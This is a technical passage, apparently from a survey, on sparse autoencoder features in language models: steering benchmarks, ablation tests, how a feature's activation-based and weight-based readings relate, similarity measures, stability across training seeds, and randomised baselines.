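*AxBench* (2025) benchmarks steering methods by scoring the steered text, without using the projected tokens. Each test pairs a written concept with a feature. A language model gives the text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, being fluent and following the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

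Sparse autoencoders did badly on this benchmark when it came out. Arad and colleagues ran it again on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B and removed features with low output scores. The table combines their results with the scores that *AxBench* reported for its own methods.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, original benchmark | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
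| Rerun, output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction learned from labelled examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold. Their strictest filter gives 2.9 times the original benchmark's score at layer 20 (0.546/0.191) and 3.4 times at layer 31 (0.470/0.140). But before any filtering, their rerun already scored 1.5 times the original at layer 20 and 2.8 times at layer 31. Compared with the rerun's unfiltered scores, the filter multiplied the result by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. These figures are the better estimate of what selecting features by output score adds.

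Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher because they sampled different instructions or because language-model judges are unstable. The order of averaging may also contribute. They average each rating over a concept's five test instructions and then take the harmonic mean, whereas the benchmark, as Jørgensen and Hansen describe it, takes the harmonic mean for each text and then averages. Averaging first never lowers the result and can raise it. For example, two texts with ratings of (2, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 2) both score 0, but their average ratings of (1, 2, 1) have a harmonic mean of 1.2.

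The paper also reports that the filtered features reach 90.7% of the best method's performance at layer 20. That percentage is the ratio to LoRA's score (0.546/0.602). Against ReFT-r1, the best representation-based method at that layer, the figure is 86.7%. The filter also drops concepts whose features fail the threshold, while the other methods' averages include every concept, so the averages aren't directly comparable. Prompting scores about twice as high as any of the filtered results.

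Jørgensen and Hansen tested autoencoder steering with better labels. They matched features to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches among features with an output score of at least 0.001, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. Steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored close to the LoRA result that *AxBench* reports, but below prompting. The LoRA comparison is approximate because the concepts and layers differ from those of the benchmark.

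They also found that features selected by the activation-based steps alone often had the effects their labels predicted. Arad and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that activations poorly predict which features steer well. The labels may explain the difference. A feature that fires throughout posts tagged "baseball" and rarely elsewhere is a broad topic feature. Text on a topic usually leads to more text on that topic, so the activations and effects of such a feature agree more easily than those of a feature that fires on a single word.

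### Whether interpretable features steer better

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared whole autoencoders. They trained 90 across three models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity, and gave each an interpretability score and a steering score. To score interpretability, a language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. The steering score follows *AxBench*.

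They measured how well interpretability agreed with steering using Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of autoencoders. It is 1 if the more interpretable one always steers better and −1 if it always steers worse. The correlation was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among autoencoders with about 50 active features per token, and close to zero or slightly negative among those with more than 500.

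Wang and colleagues then looked for features that steer well, using a measure that doesn't depend on the projected tokens. Token confidence is the average negative log-probability of the model's $k$ most likely next tokens, and they measure how much it changes when they amplify a feature:

$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k(p_{\text{steered}}) - C_k(p_{\text{original}})$$

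A feature with a large change in either direction has a strong effect on the next token, whatever that token is. Unlike the output score, this measure could pick out a feature like "primary", which promotes "school". The table compares steering scores with and without selection.

| Features used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled features | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
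| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting features by output score multiplied the steering score by 1.7 to 1.8, close to the 1.9 that Arad and colleagues found at layer 20 against their own baseline. Selecting by token confidence worked better. Wang and colleagues report an average advantage of 52.52% over the output score, but the scores in the table give 41%, 37% and 13%, an average of about 30%. The advantage may partly come from their method, because they tried several subsets of features for each autoencoder and kept the one that steered best. Liu and colleagues also report better steering on *AxBench* with features selected by their agent than with features selected by output score.

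After selecting features by token confidence, Wang and colleagues correlated each autoencoder's interpretability with its percentage gain in steering score from the selection. The correlation was −0.069, with an interval that includes zero, and they take this to mean that interpretability is irrelevant for the features that steer best. But an autoencoder that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the correlation could be near zero even if the more interpretable autoencoders still have higher steering scores after selection.

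These results also can't show whether, within one autoencoder, the features with the clearest activation-based descriptions steer best. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared scores with interventions on individual directions. It took the directions with the largest score coefficients and steered each by a quarter of a standard deviation both ways. The coefficients were about 130 to 400 times larger than the steering effects in median size. Depending on the setting, the coefficient and the effect had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of pairs, so a large coefficient did not reliably predict even the sign of the effect.

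### What ablation has found

Ablation tests whether a feature affects the output at its natural strength. Liu and Deng ablated features with coherent projected token lists in eight layers of Gemma-2-9B and eight of Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they truncated its top activating text at the token where the feature peaks, set the feature to zero and measured how much the logit of its top projected token changed. They paired each feature with one that had an incoherent list, fired at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length.

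Across the 16 layers, the median logit change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the coherent features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched ones. If the other logits stay fixed, a change of 0.8 alters the token's odds by a factor of 2.2, and a change of 7.1 by a factor of about 1,200. The coherent feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The effect was largest at the last layer tested in each model, where little computation remains between the feature and the output.

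The comparison favours the coherent features, because Liu and Deng measured both ablations on the coherent feature's top token. There is no reason to expect the matched feature to affect that token, even if it has a large effect on others. They also recorded the size of the change without its sign, so a feature that suppressed its top projected token would also have passed. Measuring each feature on its own top token and keeping the sign would fix both problems.

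Their other measure doesn't depend on the choice of token. The KL divergence compares the model's whole next-token distribution before and after the ablation:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{p_t'}$$

The median was 0.016 to 0.378 for coherent features and 0.0001 to 0.005 for matched ones, so the gap remains large. Even this gap may overstate the difference, because ablation removes $a_i d_i$ and the pairs match only on the length of $d_i$. The coherent feature is at its peak in a text chosen for it, while the matched feature just happens to be active there and may have a much smaller $a_i$. Matching on the length of $a_i d_i$ would separate the effect of a feature's content from that of its strength.

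Cho and colleagues controlled for activation strength. They studied single-token features, selected by how closely the decoder direction matched one token's embedding. At every position where a feature was active, they subtracted $a_i d_i$ and recorded the change in that token's logit. They compared each feature with a control feature of a different kind whose average activation was within a factor of two of its own. They tested every layer of seven combinations of model and autoencoder, 208 layers in all, and corrected for the number of tests.

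| Model | Autoencoder | Layers with a significant effect | Median logit change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 |

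Removing a single-token feature lowered its token's logit more than removing a control did in 178 of the 208 layers. But outside Llama, the typical effect was tiny. A logit change of −0.0024 lowers a token's odds by about 0.2%. The means are much larger than the medians, so a minority of features must account for most of the effect.

These controls are also scored on the single-token feature's own token. The selection method gives single-token features another advantage, because in a model with tied embeddings, a decoder direction that matches a token's embedding also points toward that token's output vector, so removing it lowers the token's logit along the direct path. Cho and colleagues therefore compared the features with controls whose decoder directions matched the token's embedding as closely as possible. The effect remained significant in eight of nine tests. But close matches were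 scarce, and in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B the controls lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, against 1.91 for the single-token features. Much of the effect in that layer is therefore not specific to single-token features.

In both studies, the effect of intervening on a feature depends on its layer. In Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, the average logit change that Cho and colleagues measured grew from −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers to −0.262 in the last, and with the BatchTopK autoencoders it grew from −0.006 to −0.182. Late features act directly on the output, while ablating an early one leaves many layers in which the model can compensate.

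Cho and colleagues measured how much ablating a feature changed the logit-lens readings of the layers after it. The total change was 4 to 16 times larger for early features than for late ones, but early features also have more layers after them. In a 26-layer model, the first six layers have on average nine times as many later layers as the last six, so the total would differ by about that factor even if each ablation disturbed every later layer equally. The change per later layer would be more informative.

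Llama-3.1-8B has the opposite trend. The average logit change was −1.83 in layer 1, between −0.70 and −0.85 in layers 2 to 4, and only −0.11 in layer 30. Llama's separate input and output embeddings may explain this, because a late feature that matches a token's input embedding doesn't necessarily raise that token's logit. How much other features compensate for an ablated one also varies between autoencoder families.

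### Testing what the feature detects

None of these experiments tests the activation-based reading. An analyst with labelled texts can use them to check what a feature detects. Jørgensen and Hansen compute the share of each post's tokens that activate a feature, predict that the post has a given tag if the share exceeds a threshold, and compare the predictions with the real tags. They use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged posts that have the tag) and recall (the share of tagged posts that the feature flags).

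The ordinary F1 score depends on how common a tag is, so they adjust it to a reference frequency $\pi_0$ by giving false positives a weight of

$$w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the tag's actual frequency. With their value of $\pi_0 = 0.001$, each false positive for a tag on 1% of posts counts about ten times. A feature must therefore be almost silent on other topics to score well.

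Most projected tokens have no such collection, so the analyst has to write the texts. The aim is to find out whether the feature fires on its projected tokens, just before them, or neither. The "hair" feature serves as an example:

1. Choose the words to test. Take the projected tokens, drop any that appear in hundreds of other features' lists, and merge the different spellings of a word.
2. Write about 50 texts in which the word appears without warning, such as "The next item on the list was hair". If the feature fires on "hair" here, it detects the word itself.
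3. Write about 50 openings that stop where the word is likely to come next, such as "She brushed her long brown". The model reads from left to right, so a feature that fires at the end of such an opening is responding to the context or to a prediction, not to the word.
4. Write near misses for both sets. Replace "hair" with "skin" in the full texts, and change the openings so that they lead to another word, such as "She brushed her white front", which leads to "teeth".
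5. Run the model on all the texts and record the feature's activation at every position. Divide it by the highest activation in the feature's example texts, so that a faint response doesn't count the same as a strong one.
6. Record the other features in the layer as well, which takes no extra runs of the model. If hundreds of them separate the "hair" texts from the near misses equally well, the result says little about this feature.

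Liu and colleagues also pair intended texts with near misses in their input test, and they require at least 80% of each group to behave as expected. Suppose the "hair" feature fires at the end of 40 of the 50 openings, on 5 of their 50 near misses, and on the word itself in only 3 of the 50 full texts. The openings then pass, because the feature fires on 80% of them and stays silent on 90% of their near misses, and it appears to respond to contexts that lead to "hair". With 50 texts, the 95% confidence interval for the 80% figure runs from about 67% to 89%, so a borderline result should be checked with more texts.

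Liu and colleagues' full-vocabulary scan, which uses short templates, can serve as a first pass. They compared it with Neuronpedia's example texts on 100 Gemma features. Before revision, descriptions based on the scan scored 72.7% on their input test, and descriptions based on the examples scored 82.1%. After their agent revised the descriptions, the scores were 88.5% and 91.4%. A feature that does not activate in the scan still needs to be tested on the longer texts.

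## Whether a feature with two readings is one feature

The two readings of a feature can both be correct and still differ. Amplifying the "hair" feature makes the model write "hair", which confirms the reading from its weights. If the feature fired in new texts at the end of openings such as "She brushed her long brown", that would confirm the reading from its activations. It would still be a single learned unit, with one encoder direction and one decoder direction. It is unclear whether the unit stands for one concept, and what a unit in another autoencoder would have to share with it to count as the same feature.

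### Four ways to identify a feature

Researchers identify a feature by its decoder direction, its activation pattern, its effect on the output or its description. The choice determines how much a low input score matters.

Zhang and Wang treat the decoder direction as what a unit represents and the activation as how much the unit contributes on a given input. By this criterion, a feature that fires on unexpected tokens is still the same feature, and two units with the same direction are the same feature even if they never fire on the same text.

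Someone who compares activation patterns would call those two units different. That judgment depends on the choice of text, because two units can fire together in children's stories and separately in legal documents. Someone who wants to edit a model would care more about effects and treat two units as the same if removing either one changed the output in the same way.

People usually mean the description when they use a phrase like "the hair feature", and it is the loosest of the four. Layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B has two units that fit the phrase, feature 8827 by its weights and feature 9947 by its Neuronpedia label.

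### Three measures of similarity

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, give a similarity measure for each of these criteria except the description. For features $j$ and $k$ with decoder directions of length 1, the measures are

$$s_{\text{dec}} = d_j \cdot d_k, \qquad s_{\text{act}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[a_k^2]}}, \qquad s_{\text{caus}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_j \cdot \Delta_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert\Delta_j\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert\Delta_k\rVert^2}}$$

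Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over token positions, and $\Delta_j$ is the vector of logit changes from ablating feature $j$ at a position. All three are cosines. The activation similarity, or co-activation, treats a feature's activations on a text as one vector. Two features with activations of 4, 0, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1, 0 on the same four tokens have a co-activation of 1 because the patterns are proportional. A third feature with activations of 0, 3, 0, 3 has a co-activation of 0 with both.

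### Why decoder and activation similarity are independent

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the decoder similarity of two features does not limit their activation similarity, and vice versa. The proof needs one example of each extreme.

Two features can have the same decoder direction and never fire together. Suppose the activation vector is always a multiple $z$ of one direction $g$, and $z$ is 1, 3, 1 and 3 on four tokens. One feature fires only where $z$ is at most 2, with activations of 1, 0, 1 and 0. The other fires on the remaining tokens, with activations of 0, 3, 0 and 3. Both have decoder direction $g$, so their contributions add up to $zg$ on every token and the reconstruction is perfect. Their decoder similarity is 1 and their co-activation is 0.

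Suppose the activation vector is $z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are orthogonal, and that two features both fire with activation $z$ on every token, one with decoder direction $g_1$ and the other with $g_2$. The reconstruction is again perfect, but now the co-activation is 1 and the decoder similarity is 0.

Reconstruction error therefore can't rule out either case, but the L1 sparsity penalty affects them differently. Two features with the same direction and separate texts add $z$ in total to the penalty, the same as one feature that covers all the texts. Two features that always fire together add $2z$, while a single feature along $g_1 + g_2$ would add only $\sqrt{2}\,z$, so the penalty pushes training to merge them.

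These examples specify the activations directly, without an encoder. An ordinary encoder can produce the case of identical directions if the residual stream also carries some information about context. Suppose $g$ is the direction for "hair", and a second direction $c$, at right angles to $g$, marks positions where "hair" is a prediction and not the current word:

$$x = z\,g + s\,c$$

Here $z$ is between 0 and 4, and $s$ is 1 where the model predicts "hair" and 0 where the current word is "hair". An encoder direction of $g - 5c$ gives $z - 5s$, which is positive only on the word itself. An encoder direction of $g + 5c$ with a bias of −5 gives $z + 5s - 5$, which is positive only before the word. Both features can have the decoder direction $g$, and a third feature can reconstruct the marker. In a model with tied embeddings, the two features have the same projected tokens, all forms of "hair",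 but one has an input score of 1 and the other a score close to 0.

In this example, each encoder direction has a cosine of only 0.2 with its decoder, far below the averages that Liu and Deng found in the Gemma autoencoders. Typical features are less extreme, but training does produce units whose encoder and decoder have different functions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of autoencoder features, describes units whose decoder points in the right direction but which almost never fire, because other units' encoders respond more strongly. Across two autoencoders, how well a decoder direction matched its target correlated at 0.657 with how specific the effect of ablating it was, so the match accounts for less than half of the variation in specificity.

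Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested the same separation in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li copied each trained autoencoder and shuffled the encoder directions among the features in the copy. The decoder directions stayed in place, so each feature and its copy had a decoder similarity of 1. Li then ablated each feature and its copy separately, and counted them as equivalent if the resulting changes in the output differed by at most half the size of the change from ablating the original. No pair met this standard.

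### The effect as a product of the two readings

Suvorikova and colleagues also show how the three similarities fit together. Ablating feature $j$ removes $a_j d_j$ from the activation vector. If the rest of the model responds linearly, with Jacobian $J$, the logits change by

$$\Delta_j \approx -a_j\, J d_j$$

The dot product of the changes from two features is then $a_j a_k\,(J d_j \cdot J d_k)$. If $J$ is the same on every text, only $a_j a_k$ varies, so the average is $\mathbb{E}[a_j a_k]\,(J d_j \cdot J d_k)$. Dividing by the sizes of the two effects gives

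$$s_{\text{caus}} \approx s_{\text{act}} \times \cos(J d_j,\, J d_k)$$

Causal similarity is the product of two features' co-activation and the cosine of their transformed decoders. A co-activation of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.8 give a causal similarity of 0.4. It can't exceed the co-activation, so two features that never fire on the same text have a causal similarity of 0, even if both promote only "hair". The measure compares how ablating each feature affects the same text. The cosine alone is enough to compare the effects of steering with two features at a fixed strength.

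If only the direct path to the output counts, $J$ consists of the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, and $J d_j$ is the vocabulary projection of feature $j$ up to a scale factor. The cosine then compares the two features' projections, and the co-activation compares where they fire. The two readings of a feature correspond to two factors of its effect, since the activations determine where the effect occurs and how strong it is, and the weights determine which tokens it favours.

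This correspondence depends on several approximations:

- The model must respond linearly to the ablation. Suvorikova and colleagues bound the error using the curvature of the response and the fourth power of the activations, so a few very strong activations can make it large. Their example is the function $F(z) = z + Kz^3$, which has a slope of 1 at $z = 0$. A linear approximation there predicts that removing one unit lowers the output by 1, but the true drop is $1 + K$.
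- The Jacobian must be the same on every text. If it varies, the similarity no longer splits into two factors, though a co-activation weighted by the size of the response still limits it.
- The direct path leaves out what later layers do.
- The cosine uses the scores of all 256,128 tokens, while a weight-based reading usually keeps the top 20. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can raise the cosine, so the analyst should first subtract each feature's average score.

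The later layers can also reverse the relationship between decoder similarity and effect. Suvorikova and colleagues construct two features with a large shared component that the rest of the model ignores and small components, pointing in opposite directions, that it responds to. If the small components are a tenth of the size of the shared one, the decoder similarity is 0.98 and the cosine similarity of their effects is −1. They also construct features at right angles that have identical effects.

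All these results compare two features. They don't define a similarity between a single feature's activations, which are a list of numbers over a text, and its decoder direction, which is a vector in the residual stream. The input score makes the two comparable by turning both into tokens. The theorem gives no formula for this score, but the independence carries over. In the "hair" example, the input score can be anywhere from 0 to 1 even when the projected tokens are known exactly.

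### Inferring that the feature is not real

One could conclude from a low score that the unit does not correspond to anything in the model, or that it mixes several concepts.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some directions far more common than others. They then trained autoencoders of four architectures on these activations, each with 3,200 features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input well with many units that match no underlying feature, and the weights and activations of such units might well have unrelated readings.

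But the input score is a poor way to find them. It is near zero for most features in the last third of Gemma 2's layers, where features steer best. It also fails to detect features that mix unrelated concepts. Zhang and Wang describe a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles. In an early layer of a model with tied embeddings, the projected tokens of such a feature could include both names, which would give it a perfect input score, while a feature that only prepares the model to name a capital city would score 0.

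Better evidence that a unit is real would be that it reappears when researchers retrain the autoencoder, and that removing it changes the output more than removing another feature of equal strength. To test for mixing, an analyst can group the activating texts by meaning and check which projected tokens the model considers likely in each group. A feature mixes two concepts if, for example, it promotes both philosophy words and Californian place names in every text, but each set is plausible in only one group.

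### Inferring that one reading is wrong

The score might instead be low because one of the readings is mistaken. *Query Lens* supports this, since including the later layers in the projection raised the average input score in all four of its models. Liu and colleagues provide similar evidence for written descriptions. When their agent reused lessons from features it had already interpreted, it found satisfactory descriptions of the input, the output and the link between them for 92% of new features, up from 58%. Many of the earlier failures therefore came from the agent's method.

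Even so, improving the readings does not make them agree. Most peak tokens were still missing from the improved *Query Lens* lists, and for most features whose input and output descriptions both passed Liu and colleagues' tests, the two descriptions were still of different concepts. This second sample leaves out features whose descriptions failed, so it can't show how common wrong readings are overall, but it does show that a difference between readings doesn't prove that either is wrong.

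To decide, the analyst should test each reading separately, using new texts for the activations and an intervention for the weights. If one reading fails, the analyst should repair it and compute the score again.

### Inferring that the feature needs two labels

If both readings pass, the feature may link an input condition to an output effect. Liu and colleagues call a description of this link a functional interpretation. Their example is a feature that fires on words such as "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". The description "responds to cats and promotes affectionate words" covers both the input and the output, whereas "cat feature" or "cuteness feature" covers only one. A language model rates each proposed link from 1 to 5, and its ratings of 40 features correlated at 0.81 and 0.78 with those of two interpretability researchers.

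Judges may accept a link between almost any two lists. Their agreement could be high just because they are all lenient, so these ratings also need a baseline of mismatched pairs.

Another objection is that the word "rule" does not fit the features of a residual-stream autoencoder well, because the autoencoder reconstructs what is already in the stream. If a direction for affectionate words is present when the model reads "kitten", earlier layers put it there, and the feature only detects it. The rule then belongs to the model, and the feature marks an intermediate state with a typical cause and effect. The word fits a transcoder feature better, because the encoder reads a feed-forward block's input and the decoder writes to the block's output.

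An analyst can test whether a feature's effect depends on its usual trigger by amplifying the feature in texts that lack the trigger. When Arad and colleagues amplified the "hair" feature on neutral openings, the model still produced "hair", so the effect does not require the trigger. It is still useful to label both when the feature fires, for monitoring the model, and what it promotes, for steering.

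### Matching features across training runs

If a feature were a fixed part of the language model, a second autoencoder trained on the same data should find it too. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with exactly one in the other to maximise the total cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

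An autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, shared about 30% of its features across seeds. One with 32,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of features still appeared in only one autoencoder.

Their criterion checks both sides of a feature, so it also provides evidence about whether the sides belong together. Both cosines were usually low when the encoder and decoder pairings chose different partners, and higher when they chose the same one. So the two sides tend to reproduce together or not at all, though the mathematics doesn't require this. Choosing the same partner is still a weak sign of a close match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that with limited training data, both pairings can choose the same partner while the cosines remain moderate.

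A feature that appears in only one run can still be meaningful. One of the Pythia features fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could pick out activating texts with 87% accuracy. The feature's closest match in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of 0.10. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for this contrast, so it shows only that such features exist. They conclude that a set of features is a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

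Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*, which argues that researchers should measure consistency across runs. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M and reached an average decoder cosine of about 0.80 between matched features. But they had chosen the training settings that gave the highest consistency, and a high average cosine is easier to reach than two cosines above 0.7 with the same partner. They found the highest consistency with TopK autoencoders, which keep only the strongest activations, whereas Paulo and Belrose found autoencoders with an L1 penalty more stable.

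Song and colleagues also compared written explanations of matched features. A language model rated the similarity of the explanations from 1 to 10, with an average of 1.7 for pairs with decoder cosines of about 0.1 and 8.3 for pairs above 0.58 (20 rated pairs in each range). Features with similar decoder directions tend to receive similar explanations. However, their measure uses the absolute value of the cosine, so it would wrongly count a feature with exactly the opposite direction as a perfect match, although that feature would suppress the tokens that the other promotes.

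Li's experiment shows how close a match must be before two features are interchangeable. Let $c$ be the decoder cosine of a pair, $\rho$ the co-activation, and $r$ the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. The squared difference between what the two features add to the layer, relative to the size of the first contribution, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

The product $c\rho$ is the causal similarity formula from above with the later layers left out. The smallest possible error is $1 - c^2\rho^2$, so meeting Li's limit of 0.25 requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51 even if both features fire on exactly the same tokens. Some of the features Paulo and Belrose count as shared could therefore fail Li's test. In the vision models, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed it, depending on the model, the layer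 and the size of the autoencoder.

Matches between layers in Gemma Scope may also partly reflect shared initial weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the Gemma Scope autoencoders started from the same seed. This is more plausible because Korznikov and colleagues found that decoder directions stayed close to their initial values early in training, after the loss had levelled off.

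None of these studies compared input scores between shared and unshared features. That comparison would directly test whether low agreement is a sign of an unstable feature. It would need to match features by how often they fire, because frequent features are more stable. In the autoencoders Song and colleagues trained, the average cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent.

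### Splitting and absorption

One feature in a small autoencoder often becomes several in a larger one. Suvorikova and colleagues model this splitting as a parent feature and several children that have the same decoder direction and divide up the texts on which the parent activates. If a child accounts for a share $m_i$ of the parent's squared activation, its co-activation with the parent is $\sqrt{m_i}$. For example, a "hair" feature might split into one for human hair, with 64% of the squared activation, and one for animal hair, with 36%. Their co-activations with the parent would be 0.8 and 0.6, and their co-activation with each other would be 0.

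All three features have the same projected tokens, so the weights can't show the split. Their input scores can differ widely, because the children may activate most strongly on different words. Someone who identifies features by decoder direction counts one feature here, while someone who uses activation patterns counts at least two.

In absorption, a specific feature replaces a general feature on some inputs. Suppose one feature fires on words that start with "L", and another fires on "lion". Training can reduce the sparsity penalty by switching off the general feature on "lion" and adding its direction to the specific one. If the two originally fired equally strongly on "lion", the penalty from these features falls by 29%, from 2 times one activation to 1.41 times. The specific feature's new decoder direction has a cosine of 0.71 with its old one.

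The two readings then differ in a way that barely affects the input score. The "lion" feature still fires only on "lion", which is still near the top of its projected tokens, so its input score stays high. But its projected tokens may now include other words that start with "L", on which it never fires. The general feature still promotes "L" words but doesn't fire on "lion". A set measure such as the Jaccard index would reflect the extra words in the "lion" feature's list. To detect the general feature's missing activation, the analyst has to test it on "lion" directly.

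Some pairs of features overlap only partly. Suvorikova and colleagues trained small autoencoders on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model for children's stories, and used a method that distributes each feature's squared activation among its counterparts in another run. Two features in different runs both had "mom", "dad" and "my" as top tokens. On stories about families, the method assigned 99% of the first feature's squared activation to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's total, so the two are related but not interchangeable.

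### Comparing families of autoencoders

Matching features by description lets us compare autoencoders trained with different methods, because a feature for "Paris" has the same label in each. Cho and colleagues used features that respond to a single word for this comparison. After ablating each feature, they used the logit lens at the same layer to read the average rank of its token. They counted the feature as showing "recovery" if the rank was at most twice its earlier value, with a floor of 5 so that tiny changes near the top didn't count as failures.

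| Model | Autoencoder | Features showing recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope | 95.5% |

Cho and colleagues interpret the high recovery values for Llama Scope as redundancy, meaning that other features carry the same information and make up for the missing one. Despite its name, recovery is measured at the layer of the ablation, before any later layer can respond. A high value means that removing the feature barely changed the token's rank.

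Tied embeddings could explain much of the gap. The selection method picks decoder directions close to a token's input embedding, and in the Llama models these directions may have little effect on the token's output score. The token may then start at a poor rank, which has more room to double. The ablations described in the previous section also fit badly with redundancy as an explanation, because the median drop in the token's final logit was far larger in Llama-3.1-8B than in any Gemma model.

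Llama Scope and Gemma Scope also differ in language model, training data and autoencoder size, so comparisons within one model are cleaner. For 627 pairs of features matched by token in two Gemma models, ablating the BatchTopK feature disturbed later layers more than ablating its Gemma Scope counterpart. In a test on 142 features in layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B that varied only the activation function, the JumpReLU version had a larger effect than the TopK one. Cho and colleagues conclude that the activation function alone can't explain the differences between families. Two features with the same label can thus have different effects, and an agreement score from one family may not hold for another.

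### What a randomised autoencoder would show

Training an autoencoder with random parts tests how much agreement arises without any learned features. Korznikov and colleagues trained three such controls on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The frozen-decoder control has random decoder directions that never change. The frozen-encoder control has random encoder directions, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. The soft-frozen control lets each decoder direction move, but keeps its cosine with the random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

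On several standard tests, the best control scored close to fully trained autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The best control differed between tests. The soft-frozen control matched full training on editing, while the frozen-decoder control scored only about 0.56 on the same autoencoder architecture.

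These tests don't include token overlap, but the design of each control suggests what it would score. With a frozen decoder in an early layer of a model with tied embeddings, some overlap would follow from geometry alone. The residual stream there is largely the current token's embedding, and training pushes each feature's encoder to fire when the stream contains a lot of its random decoder direction. This happens on tokens whose embeddings lie closest to that direction, which are also the tokens that score highest in the vocabulary projection. The overlap would probably be lower than a trained feature's, because the 20 tokens closest to a random direction are mostly rare ones that hardly occur in the corpus.

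The frozen encoder would also produce some agreement, because the decoder adapts to whatever activates the feature. If $y$ is the part of the activation vector that the other features leave unexplained, the direction that minimises the error is

$$d_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\, y]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}$$

This is an average of $y$ weighted by activation, so in an early layer it contains the embeddings of the tokens on which the feature fires.

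The soft-frozen control is a poor baseline for a weight-based reading, even though its directions stay close to random. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with the embedding of "hair". In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with the closest of the 256,128 token embeddings, if the embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, so "hair" would easily top the feature's projected list. A cosine of 0.6 is also well above the average that Cho and colleagues found between an ordinary feature and its top activating token, so soft-frozen features could have projected lists as clear as those of many trained ones.

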